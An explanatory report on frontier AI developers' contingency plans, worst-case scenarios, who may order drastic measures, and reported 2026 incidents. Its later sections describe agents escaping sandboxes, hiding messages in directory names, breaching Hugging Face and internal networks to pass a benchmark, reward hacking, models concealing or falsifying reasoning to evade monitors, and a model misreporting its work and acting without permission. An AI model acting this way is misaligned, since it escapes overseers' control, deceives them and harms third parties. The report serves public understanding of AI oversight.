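# Safety contingency plans inside AI companies and who should decide on drastic measures

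## AI companies, worst cases and who counts as an insider

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some employees of these companies think a future model could cause a disaster, possibly even human extinction, and both they and their employers have begun to prepare for one. Part of that preparation concerns drastic measures, which are safety steps that give up large revenue or are hard to reverse, such as stopping training, deleting a model or closing the company. People inside and outside the companies disagree about who has the right to order such steps.

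California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a version of the term. Under the law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model of this class. The law places heavier duties on "large" developers, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a model. Staff first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its simulated neurons.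 Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and developers usually alternate it with rounds of testing. Engineers then add tools and filters around the model, and the company deploys the finished system.

The weights matter more here than anything else in that process. They are numbers in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model, given enough computing power, so deleting a model means destroying every copy. While the developer has the only copy, customers use the model over the internet and the developer can cut them off. Once the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, or someone has stolen them, nobody can take them back.

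### Harm before release

A company can also use a model without releasing it, which is called internal deployment. This usually comes before any public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the practice, starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will be used inside the companies that build them. The main use is AI research. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers increasingly rely on their own models to write code and run experiments. The paper also raises the possibility that someone inside a company could misuse a powerful unreleased system with no outsider watching.

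A model that only its maker uses can still hurt people, because it runs on real computers, often with more freedom than the public version will ever have. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the company may configure the model differently for internal use, give it access to systems that no customer could touch, and assign it high-stakes work.

A real incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that existed only inside the company, and adds that the models were operating under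 reduced safeguards.

A company that first checks whether a model is safe just before release is too late to prevent some kinds of harm, but outside scrutiny mostly starts at release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts this with drug companies, which must show the American regulator their trial plans and results before and during testing. California has gone some way in that direction. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The company writes this summary itself, and it contains much less than a trial protocol.

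### The worst cases

Insiders mostly talk about a large cyberattack, help with biological weapons, and loss of control.

The least exotic worst case is a cyberattack. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports that top executives at several AI companies expect an attack that cuts off financial services, internet connections, or even power and water. The attacker might be a criminal using a model already on the market, or a group of AI agents (systems that pursue long tasks with little supervision) that escaped from a company's test. Criminals already use AI for smaller attacks. Curi's example is a lone hacker who allegedly used Chinese-made models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

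The fear with biological weapons is that a model will give an untrained person help that once only an expert could give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a more recent warning from an international group of experts that AI skill at tasks such as pathogen design is lowering the expertise an attacker needs. An attacker also has to obtain materials, though, and it is hard to assess how much protection that still gives.

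Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Definitions vary in strictness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems could not yet do this. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the RAND research institute, uses the term more broadly for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI and the consequences could be catastrophic.

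The July incident comes much closer to RAND's definition than to the stricter one. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that one agent led the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 others followed, and none of them alerted a human. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped investigate and wrote that the hack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is a considered impression from someone who saw the records, not a measurement. Nothing in the accounts suggests that OpenAI had lost the ability to switch the agents off.

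The usual explanation of how such an episode could become a worst case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a stronger successor, which then helps build an even stronger one, faster than people can understand the new systems. If one of those systems had goals that conflicted with human ones, people might have little chance of noticing or containing it in time.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition covers developing and storing a model as well as deploying it,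 so it applies to unreleased models too.

That threshold is very low compared with what some insiders have in mind. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A country can recover from a billion-dollar cyberattack but not from extinction, so a measure that would be absurd as a response to a cyberattack might be reasonable as a response to a threat of extinction. The evidence about extinction is also much weaker. Investigators can study the records that cyberattacks leave, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) concedes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction, so Hubinger's figure is a sincere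 guess by a well-placed person.

### Four kinds of preparation

News coverage tends to describe everyone involved as preparing for the worst. They are doing at least four different things.

A spokesperson told Curi that OpenAI rehearses for emergencies with exercises in which teams work through a range of possible scenarios. Companies in any industry run such exercises to find out beforehand who calls whom, who can shut what down, and which of those steps fails. Somani and colleagues recommend holding them regularly. They also found that the AI companies' published policies had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, a gap the exercises would have to fill.

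Planning for the political aftermath starts from the same imagined disaster but has a different purpose. Executives ask how the public and Congress will react, whom they will blame, and which laws will follow. According to Curi, this planning consists mainly of hurrying to educate members of Congress. It might produce better laws, but it does nothing to make the disaster less likely or to limit the damage when it happens. A company could be ready for congressional hearings and still not know how it would contain the model.

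Other plans call for withholding or stopping a model. These can cost a company serious money, and they bear most directly on who should decide. Many begin in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A contingency plan is a decision made in advance about what to do if a stated bad event happens, and OpenAI has a small-scale example. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that a monitoring system there alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule sets a trigger, an action and a deadline, and makes stopping the default when people are unsure. On a larger scale, OpenAI and Anthropic have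 both said that they stopped development over safety concerns and resumed once new safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

Private survival plans belong in a different category. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, mentions Anthropic employees who were scouting remote properties as private refuges. Buying such a property shows how frightened a person is, but not what their employer would do. The distinction is a little less clear when the refuge is for colleagues. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the team that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work. According to Fortune (2025), his reason was that governments would want the technology badly enough to put its makers in danger, not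 that a model might malfunction.

### Who decides and who knows

A company's shareholders normally elect its directors, who have the formal power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive and to approve the largest decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week. The executives run the business and ordinarily decide what to train, when to release it and how much to spend on safety.

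Frontier developers depart from this pattern. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its head answers to the parent company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of those directors. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as now a listed company worth about $1 trillion, so members of the public own shares and can sell them if they dislike a decision.

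An insider here means a current or recent employee, executive, director or trustee of a frontier developer. This includes Altman and Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off much of the recent alarm. It excludes Cotra, even though OpenAI gave the investigators access. Most insiders have no formal say over a release. Researchers and safety staff run the tests and read the results, often before anyone else. They can then advise, object, refuse to take part, resign or go public.

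Their knowledge has limits as well. Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, says in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that the company is now full of "silos and secrets" and admits to having very little idea of what happens there overall. Vendrov also considered confidentiality agreements when choosing what to tell. Outsiders therefore hear from people who each saw one part of a company and may not be free to describe all of it.

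Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors), wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, the people with formal power already share much of the researchers' worry, and telling them about the danger again will not change what they do. Unlike the researchers, they are also responsible for the company's finances.

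Important decisions also don't always reach a company's leaders. On 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. The staff had the authority to stop the test, and doing so would have caused little disruption, but they had no reason to think that the alert was more serious than it looked.

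That decision raises the same questions as drastic measures, on a much smaller scale: who may make a costly safety decision, what evidence they need, and whom they answer to.

The evidence is nearly always incomplete. A developer can test a model for dangerous skills, but test results do not reliably predict how it will behave in real use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A developer can also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that such arguments cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A company that waits for proof may act too late to prevent a disaster, but if it acts without proof, it may misread the evidence and delete model weights worth billions of dollars, which is hard to reverse.

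Accountability is no simpler. The engineer on call answers to a manager, the chief executive to the board, and the board to shareholders or, in Anthropic's case, partly to a trust. Nobody in that chain answers to the people who would lose power or water unless a government requires it. Some people would still leave the decision with the company because it knows its models best. Others want staff to be ready to act if the company won't, or want governments to decide. Some think warnings like Hubinger's are too weak to justify drastic measures by anyone.

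## What has been reported about insiders' preparations

Most of what the public knows about these preparations comes from three news reports from the autumn of 2026 and two older stories about founders of OpenAI. Some commentators have conflated these accounts, but their sources vary greatly in quality. Only a small part of the material concerns a decision that somebody has made, and the rest is fears, conversations and guesses about how other people will react.

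### Survival supplies and a bunker, 2016 to 2023

The oldest report is also the best sourced, because it comes from Sam Altman himself. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he tried not to think too much about the end of the world, but that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water and Israeli army gas masks. He also had "a big patch of land in Big Sur", on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. Futurism's *Just in Case* quotes these remarks and treats the stockpile as something Altman could turn to if AI caused the catastrophe.

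Altman may well have been worried about AI, but the supplies would suit a nuclear war or an epidemic better. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and people buy antibiotics and gas masks because they are worried about disease or a chemical attack. OpenAI was also less than a year old at the time and years away from a model that could do anyone much harm.

Many rich people in Silicon Valley also prepared refuges for reasons unrelated to AI. *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, collects examples. The investor Peter Thiel bought 193 hectares near Wanaka in New Zealand in 2015. Antonio García Martínez, a former product manager at Facebook, bought woodland on an island and stocked it with generators, solar panels and ammunition. The investor Reid Hoffman guessed that more than half of the Silicon Valley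 billionaires he knew had made some preparation of this kind. Huxiu attributes the earlier purchases to fear of a pandemic or social unrest. A refuge is therefore weak evidence of what its owner thinks about AI, unless the owner gives AI as the reason.

Ilya Sutskever promised his team a bunker and gave AI as the reason. Futurism traces the remark to *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao. According to Huxiu, Sutskever made it in the summer of 2023 at a meeting with new researchers. He said the bunker would protect the company's core scientists and that going inside would be optional.

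That last detail makes the remark sound a little like a joke, but it isn't obviously one, and his listeners had reason to take a chief scientist seriously. Huxiu describes the bunker only as a proposal, and none of these accounts mentions OpenAI choosing a site, setting aside money or assigning anyone to the job. The threat he had in mind was governments, so even a finished bunker would not have restrained a model.

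The Korea Daily reports that bankruptcy filings from 2023 showed foundations linked to FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, discussing the purchase of the Pacific island nation of Nauru to build shelters for a catastrophe that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity. Nobody carried out the plan. Articles about Anthropic often mention it because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had invested $500 million in the company. However, investing in an AI company does not make someone an insider, and the filings contain nothing about what Anthropic's staff were planning.

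### The report about remote land, September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Axios published warnings from Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, both under their own names. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Marks thought that extinction or something similarly bad could come within the next few years. These remarks appeared around the time that Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, which Huamani (2026) covered for the Associated Press in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

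The statements by Hubinger and Marks are the best sourced from that autumn, because readers know who the two men are, what they work on and exactly what they wrote. But both men described their beliefs, and neither mentioned any preparations.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that early employees of Anthropic had discussed buying land in remote parts of the United States, as somewhere to go if AI went badly wrong. News outlets around the world then retold the story in versions that contradict one another. DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026) is a short item on a Chinese technology news site, while the Korea Daily ran a longer article in English. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) is a brief Russian-language summary from Azerbaijan, and Huxiu mentioned the land in its commentary on bunkers.

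| Retelling | When the talk took place | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| DoNews, 27 September | Now | Early employees plan to buy land and build hidden shelters |
| The Korea Daily, 27 September | Now | Employees are scouting for properties, under a headline about tech workers buying bunkers |
| Vesti.az, 6 October | In Anthropic's early days | Employees seriously discussed buying land but did not buy any |
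| Huxiu, 9 October | Now | Early employees are considering buying land |

The reports suggest that people talked about buying land, but give no good reason to think anyone bought any. Only the headline in The Korea Daily reports a purchase, and the article beneath it describes people "seeking to purchase" land and scouting for it. Vesti.az states that the Journal described a discussion, not a completed purchase. No version identifies a buyer, a plot or a price.

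The timing is harder to settle. Three of the four accounts put the talk in the present, but this is weak evidence because they all ultimately depend on the same newspaper. The discrepancy may come from the word "early". An "early employee" could be someone who joined Anthropic in its first year and started looking at land in 2026, or someone who discussed the idea in that first year and then forgot about it. A hurried translator could easily confuse the two. Both versions may also be partly right, if the conversation started early and continued.

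The Korea Daily's article is inconsistent about who was looking for land. Its opening paragraph connects the search with engineers who had recently left Anthropic and Google, while its closing paragraph says current Anthropic employees were looking, some of them with laptop stickers that read "There is no going back to normal". The article also says developers were resigning "in droves" and names two, Coxon and Robert O'Callahan, who had worked at Google DeepMind. It does not connect either with a search for land.

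DoNews made the strongest claims. It reported that the employees were privately drawing up a contingency plan for a loss of control, regularly played out doomsday scenarios in a private channel on the messaging service Slack, and had adopted the slogan from the stickers as their creed. According to a notice under the item, an AI model generated the text. The item also attributes a reply to Anthropic, that its more than 3,500 employees hold a variety of views and that such discussions are normal. The reply is plausible, but a machine-written summary is weak evidence that Anthropic gave it.

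Even on the most dramatic reading, individuals arranged the land privately. Anthropic does not pay for or organise a refuge in any of the four retellings, and an employee does not need permission to buy a cabin.

### Planning for a public revolt, October 2026

Curi reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen if a catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. They expected the first serious real-world harm from unsafe AI to increase public hostility towards the technology and its best-known leaders, including Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They also expected some of the anger to reach President Trump, who has been reluctant to regulate AI.

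The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. They also thought Democrats would find this difficult. Many members of Congress are old and know little about the technology, and a sudden slowdown in data centre construction could damage an economy that now depends on it. A shutdown would also not affect models whose weights people have already downloaded.

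This explains why the companies were putting so much effort into briefing Congress. According to Curi, executives knew that no regulation could pass at the time but wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. Some Democrats had already proposed banning superintelligence or pausing advanced development. Requiring a kill switch on advanced systems had support from both parties and some of the industry, although experts doubted anyone could turn off all AI systems. One Democratic aide thought the parties would cooperate in a real crisis, as they had during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis.

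This account omits the most important thing to know about the briefings, which is what the executives were telling members of Congress. Educating Congress might mean arguing for strict limits that would apply equally to a company's competitors, or making sure that any law passed after a disaster was one the company could accept.

The South Korean bank thefts show why American companies might expect blame even when an attacker relies mainly on Chinese-made models. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found that the hacker had also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding places to sell the stolen data. After a much larger attack, a detail like that could matter a lot in a congressional hearing.

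The companies confirmed very little. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged the preparedness exercises and added, "These scenarios are not treated as inevitable." This confirms emergency drills, which are unsurprising, but leaves open whether executives were also rehearsing a public revolt. That claim comes only from people whom Curi does not name.

OpenAI's wording also seems to conflict with Curi's account of the industry, in which many leading researchers and executives reportedly think a major incident is inevitable, but the two can be reconciled. A company can prepare for an incident without taking the position that one will happen, even if some of its leaders privately think it will.

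Many industry insiders went further and told Curi that they expected a major event within the next six to 12 months, by October 2027 at the latest. This forecast is hard to use because Curi does not say how many people made it, how many disagreed or how confident any of them were. "Major event" is also vague, and some of the insiders may not have meant anything as severe as the attack the executives were planning for. If attackers took one large bank offline for a day in March 2027, some of these insiders could say that they had been right, and a sceptic could reasonably disagree.

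The forecast still deserves some weight. People inside the companies have seen unreleased models and internal incident reports that outsiders have not, and their experience is most relevant to disasters like cyberattacks. But an attack on a power grid also depends on the attackers' intentions and the quality of the grid's defences, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of either. The forecast is a good enough reason to start preparing, but not to delete a model.

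A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* slightly exaggerated the claim. It attributed the forecast to "industry experts", which makes it sound like an independent assessment, although it came from people in the business. It also described the scenarios as ones in which a rogue AI wreaks havoc, whereas Curi had included an ordinary criminal using a model already on sale. The article was more measured than most of the coverage in comparing the planning to the business continuity exercises that other companies run.

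### Doubts about releasing or training models, November 2026

The report most directly relevant to drastic measures is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November. It describes arguments at both companies about their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the arguments told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

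People at the two companies, and researchers elsewhere, were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use and whether to train new models at all. They disagreed about how bad the situation was. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the models, while others were unconvinced and wanted the companies to stop training entirely.

One of their two technical concerns is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things out and receives a reward when it passes a test. The method has driven much of the recent progress in AI. But it rewards whatever earns a high score, which can include cheating or getting around a safety rule, and more capable models are better at finding such shortcuts.

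The other concerns supervision. Researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning before they act, so that a person or another program can catch a dangerous plan. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models now show less of their reasoning, and sometimes hide it altogether or write a misleading version to satisfy the monitors. If so, monitoring is becoming less reliable just as training gives models a stronger incentive to evade it. One researcher thought models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many existing safety methods would then "sort of go out the window".

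Some of this is easy to confirm, including that the unreleased models are far stronger than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

The claims about control are harder to assess. Mills's sources described the models as difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. That could mean that models keep finding holes in the test environments, as they did in July, which is alarming but gives engineers specific flaws to fix. It could also mean that staff cannot stop a model once it has got out, which would be far more serious. Nothing in the public record of the July attack supports this second interpretation.

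The number of sources is impressive for a story built on anonymous interviews, so it is very unlikely that one or two disgruntled employees misled Mills. But it doesn't show how common the fear is. Some of the sources were outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean several dozen people or most of the research staff. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, but confidentiality agreements and the fear of losing a job keep people quiet, so some worried employees may have been unwilling to talk. Only something like an anonymous staff survey could establish how many employees are worried.

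In the replies Mills reports, neither company denies that the arguments were taking place. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the release of models. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed one of the proposed solutions, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In this view, the company's responsibility begins during training and extends to its own use of a model. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks withholding a model from customers is enough, since a model that hides its reasoning is just as hard to supervise when only employees use it.

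Anthropic added that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. The delay carries more weight than the promise because the company actually did it. The promise is only that Anthropic "may" act, which does not commit it to anything, and the statement does not specify what finding would make it hold a model back or who would decide. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious agents is a much smaller measure, but unlike Anthropic's statement, it is a real contingency plan.

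Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who understood what release would involve feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. This seems to conflict with Marks's observation that concern rises with seniority. Marks may have meant senior researchers, while these employees meant the people who run the business. Or executives may be as frightened as anyone, and their staff may be judging them by how fast the company keeps moving. In public, at least, the leaders sound worried. Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. Hubinger, quoting an essay by Amodei, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

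### Which kind of preparation each report describes

OpenAI's exercises are the only preparations in these reports that are clearly emergency rehearsals, and the only ones a company has openly confirmed. Outsiders don't know which scenarios the teams practise or whether the exercises have changed anything. Anthropic may well run similar exercises, but it refused to comment to Curi.

Only Curi's report describes planning for the political aftermath. The account is detailed and plausible, and companies this exposed to regulation are probably thinking about the subject, but it relies on unnamed sources.

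Mills's report is about withholding or stopping a model, the measure with the largest gap between discussion and planning. Her sources describe arguments about whether to release or train models, but not an agreed rule for stopping, with a trigger and someone responsible for acting on it. Anthropic's delay to pre-training and OpenAI's stricter requirements are decisions, but both came from the companies, and neither means giving up on a model.

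Altman's supplies, Sutskever's bunker and the talk of remote land are private survival plans, although Sutskever wanted the bunker for a group of colleagues. Altman described his own supplies, Hao reported Sutskever's remark in a book, and many readers have seen the land story only in versions that differ on basic facts. These stories have the least to do with how anyone would handle a dangerous model, but they have attracted some of the most excited headlines, as well as charges of hypocrisy.

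None of these reports documents a plan by staff to disable or destroy a model. The closest is that some of Mills's sources want their employers to stop training, but that is a demand addressed to management. The "secret plan" for a loss of control that DoNews describes concerns land and shelters. A sabotage plan could still exist, since employees who intended to carry one out would have good reason to hide it from reporters, but these reports provide no evidence of one.

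## What a company can do, from delaying a release to deleting a model

A company that thinks one of its models is dangerous has many options short of destroying it. The table below lists measures that the company's own leaders can lawfully order, as distinct from sabotage by staff. The order of severity is approximate, since withdrawing a popular model, for example, could cost more than deleting an experimental one.

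| Measure | Who normally approves it | How fast it works | Can the company undo it? | Who bears the cost | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or cancel a release | Chief executive, advised by safety staff | At once | Yes | The company and waiting customers | Staff may still use the model |
| Release to selected users | Chief executive, advised by safety staff | At once | Yes, until the model is widely available | Excluded customers and testers | The model may misbehave for trusted users too |
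| Restrict internal deployment | Heads of research and security | Minutes to days | Yes | Researchers, who lose time and tools | Someone may steal the weights |
| Stop a training run | On-call staff in an emergency, otherwise senior research and safety leaders | Seconds to hours | Usually, from a saved copy | The company, through delay and idle chips | Saved copies and older models remain |
| Withdraw a model in use | Chief executive | Minutes to days | Yes | Customers who depend on it | Published or stolen copies still run |
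| Delete the weights | Chief executive, and probably the board | Hours, or much longer if copies are scattered | Only by training again | Shareholders and investigators | Missed copies, known methods and rivals' models |
| Hand work to a rival | Board, and often shareholders | Months | Rarely | Shareholders and staff | The rival may make the same mistakes |
| Close the company | Board and shareholders | Months or years | No | Shareholders, staff and customers | Weights and staff may go to a less careful company |

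OpenAI delayed releases, limited access, restricted internal use and stopped training in 2026, so there is evidence about how those measures work. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer deleting a leading model for safety reasons, handing its work to a rival or closing. The last three rows are therefore based on ordinary company law and some guesswork.

### Delaying or cancelling a release

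On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model, GPT-6 Astra. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also voluntarily told the White House.

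OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. It used the delay to isolate the model more strictly, encrypt the saved copies of its weights and extend its monitoring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. This made monitoring, one of the most important safeguards, less reliable.

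The company took a stronger step on 28 September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the launch was days or weeks away. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

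GPT-6.1 Astra was also better at finishing difficult work without help, and Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Jain as saying it had improved on "laziness". These changes may be connected, because training that rewards a model for finishing the job could easily make it less likely to stop and ask.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and advises the leadership, which decides. Cancelling was less disruptive than it might have been, because customers missed only an upgrade and could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which had come out that same month. The company said it would instead work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable, so the same problem may return in them.

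Cancelling a release does not by itself stop employees from using the model. Jain said that development should be safe in either setting, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", which suggests that the bar for internal use is lower.

### Releasing to selected users

A company can also give a model to people it trusts before, or instead of, giving it to everyone. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the purpose was to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities. A model that finds security flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it makes sense to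 give it to defenders first. A few days is a short head start for a large organisation, though, and the continuing limits on the strongest capabilities probably matter more.

Anthropic has made a more lasting split between versions of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. In June 2026 it released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". With a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the version with fewer safeguards only to a limited number of vetted American organisations, for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

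That restriction also affected the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute got no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Limits meant to keep a dangerous tool from attackers can also keep it from the people best qualified to find its faults. The article links the decision to concern about tightening American government controls, which may have had as much to do with it as Anthropic's own caution.

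Choosing users carefully works best when the danger is misuse. It helps much less when the model itself disobeys, because the model can still deceive honest customers. GPT-6.1 Astra had faults of this kind, and releasing it only to respectable companies would have exposed those companies to them.

### Why withholding a release is not enough

OpenAI had no planned release to delay for the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The company's first statement called it a "pre-release model", but the later technical report describes a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part in the attack.

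The trouble began in May 2026, while OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. But they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, an internal service with internet access. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later another agent got Artifactory to send a request to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later had to respond did not know that the agents had built a message board or how much it mattered.

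On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out Artifactory. Engineers removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the agents' message board. The engineers then restarted the cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board, where they hid messages in directory names. They found Hugging Face credentials exposed online, then used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and collect more credentials. From 13 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

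An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests, three days after Hugging Face had told the public about the attack.

The agents' immediate goal was to pass a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but believed the grading software would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

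A public release would probably have had more protection than this internal test. OpenAI later found that running a model with the customer version's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The company also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate the system's effectiveness, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using hindsight. The monitors it had at the time of the tests were not running on them.

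Restricting internal deployment deals with this danger more directly. After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. For Astra, the company added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

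Most of the inconvenience falls on researchers, including safety researchers, who need to run a model to study it. OpenAI therefore gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving to the new environments. A model that nobody is running can't attack anyone, but someone could still steal its weights.

### Stopping training

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in three months. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The second halt came after an agent training on search tasks escaped its sandbox on 20 September, using a gap in the network filter to reach a public chatbot.

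This time the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. But they took about two and a half hours to end the run, according to 吴's (2026) report for Chinese state television, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*. The kill switch also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which might explain some of the delay.

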